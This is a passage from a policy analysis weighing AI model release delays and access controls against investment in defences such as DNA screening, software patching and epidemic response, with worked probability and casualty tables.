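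Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the buffer as a race. A developer gives a model to selected defenders and plans a public release later. The head start is useful only if the defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish first is:

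P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders get a one-year head start before a model is released. They need two years on average to finish their work, while attackers need three months to find a substitute for the model. The defenders have an 11% chance of finishing first. That chance would still be about 11% if the developer never released the model, because attackers would usually find a substitute long before the defenders finished.

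The next table applies the formula to attackers who need six months on average, which is close to recent estimates of the open-weight lag.

| Average time defenders need | Chance of finishing first, six-month head start | One-year head start | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Six months | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| One year | 26% | 32% | 33% |
| Two years | 14% | 18% | 20% |

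For defenders who need two years to prepare, doubling the head start from six months to a year raises the chance of being ready in time from 14% to 18%. Halving the time they need instead raises it to 26%. Under these assumptions, spending money to speed up slow defences would help more than restricting access for longer.

Even the 14% is probably too high for something like a law. The formula assumes that a project is as likely to finish in its first month as in any later one, which isn't true of legislation. Commey also cautions that the open-weight lag isn't the same as the time needed by a particular attacker, who might steal access sooner or be unable to use an open model at all.

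Faster AI progress would make defence harder because new dangerous capabilities could arrive before defenders had dealt with earlier ones. Suppose a new one appears every eight months and each needs its own defence, which takes two years to build. On average, attackers would then have access to three capabilities for which no defence was finished. Delaying each release by six months would reduce that to 2.25. If capabilities appeared every four months, the average would be six without the delay and 4.5 with it. A defence that works against several threats, such as a stockpile of respirators, would help more than a separate defence for each.

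### What a delay achieves by itself

Righetti estimates that engineered epidemics cause 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI coaching. These estimates let us compare a delay with a defence. Suppose developers can withhold the coaching for six months, after which everyone has it. Suppose also that a government can halve the deaths from every epidemic, but needs two years to build the capacity. The table gives the total expected deaths over ten years.

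| Plan | Expected deaths over ten years | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 140,000 | – |
| Six-month delay only | 134,000 | 6,000 |
| Defence only, started at once | 84,000 | 56,000 |
| Delay, and defence started at once | 78,000 | 62,000 |
| Delay, and defence started a year late | 85,000 | 55,000 |

The delay alone prevents about 4% of the deaths, or 6,000, so it would be worth having if its drawbacks were small. If the delay made the government feel safe enough to start building its defences a year late, the result would be slightly worse than with no delay and an immediate start.

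In this example, the delay prevents the same 6,000 deaths whether or not the government builds anything. The effects of the two measures add up because the calculation assumes the danger is the same every year. The argument for an adaptation buffer is stronger when most of the danger comes soon after attackers get the capability.

In software security, the value of delaying a model's release can depend heavily on the repairs made during the delay. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 old flaws in the systems that run a power grid, and defenders with early access can fix 100 a month. A six-month delay would leave 400 flaws for attackers to find. If the defenders fixed nothing, attackers would still find all 1,000, but six months later. Defenders without early access to the model might not know what to repair.

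### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two measures complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Early access and software repair are complements in the power-grid example. DNA screening and AI models that refuse to help disguise an order are also complements.

Measures that work independently are usually partial substitutes, like the release control and the better response in the earlier invented example. A government could still sensibly pay for both.

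Tse and colleagues apply this kind of substitution to release decisions. In their framework, a society's resilience determines how much risk it can absorb, so the same open-weight model might be too dangerous to release now but acceptable after defences improve. Preparedness would therefore let developers relax their controls. But published weights reach every country, including those with weak hospitals and no DNA screening. A developer who judged the risk by its own country's defences would underestimate the danger in less prepared countries.

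The measures can also compete for a fixed budget. The Stimson Center argues that focusing on access may divert money and political attention from patching and resilience. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027. But it doesn't show that restrictions caused the proposed cut, and AI companies bear much of the cost of release controls. Competition for officials' attention is more plausible, because the same few people may handle both an emergency order and a programme to help hospitals.

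The two compete most directly when a restriction also keeps a tool from defenders. According to Commey, restriction gives attackers an advantage if they can find a substitute sooner than defenders can. A criminal may be willing to buy stolen access, while a hospital has to follow the law and its own purchasing rules. Commey reports that Hugging Face, which ran into refusals from hosted models after its breach in July 2026, now recommends keeping those models' safeguards but having a vetted model ready to run privately for work they refuse.

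Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by public release, immediate release of weights with safeguards, and immediate release with few limits. Across 2,048 combinations of invented inputs, releasing weights with safeguards was best in 44% of cases, the head start in 31%, and controlled access in 18%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of cases, nearly the same share as releasing weights with safeguards.

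In Commey's results, controlled access was best in only 2.5% of cases when misuse by opportunistic attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38% when it was in the highest quarter. The results therefore depend partly on how many people would attempt an attack only if help were easy to get, which nobody has measured.

Some institutions could help release controls and preparedness support each other. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to check AI-assisted reports of software flaws and send them to government agencies and infrastructure operators. If it works, restricted access would produce more useful warnings, which would also benefit organisations without access to the restricted model. The announcement included no results on repair times or harm prevented.

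### Lone novices, organised groups and states

Release controls help most against lone novices. In Commey's main example, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would find a substitute for a restricted model within a year. Almost no opportunistic attackers would, so they would gain the most from an immediate public release. Even safeguards that an expert can remove may discourage them.

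The buffer may also be longer for a novice than the open-weight lag suggests. The developer of Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Toner estimates that a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Defenders have more time if a novice has to wait for that to happen than if the novice can pay somebody else to run an altered model.

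An organised group can pay for computers, false identities or a corrupt insider. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise but still released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. AI could supply some of the expertise such a group lacks, so withholding a new capability might help a good deal at first. But the group could probably use an open-weight equivalent within months. Release controls would then only have delayed the group, and stopping it would depend on police work, screening and other barriers outside the AI system.

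A powerful state may already have an equivalent model or be able to steal one. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could secure their weights against a superpower. They think trying could take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

Commey shows that if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restricting another one leaves the state's capability unchanged and may take useful tools from defenders. The restriction would be worthwhile only if it prevented enough harm by other people to outweigh the loss to defenders. Protection against the state itself has to come almost entirely from preparedness, through early detection, attribution, repaired software and the capacity to treat victims. A small pariah state, however, may have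 trained scientists and laboratories but no advanced AI of its own. A release control could delay such a state for as long as it can't steal or download a good enough model.
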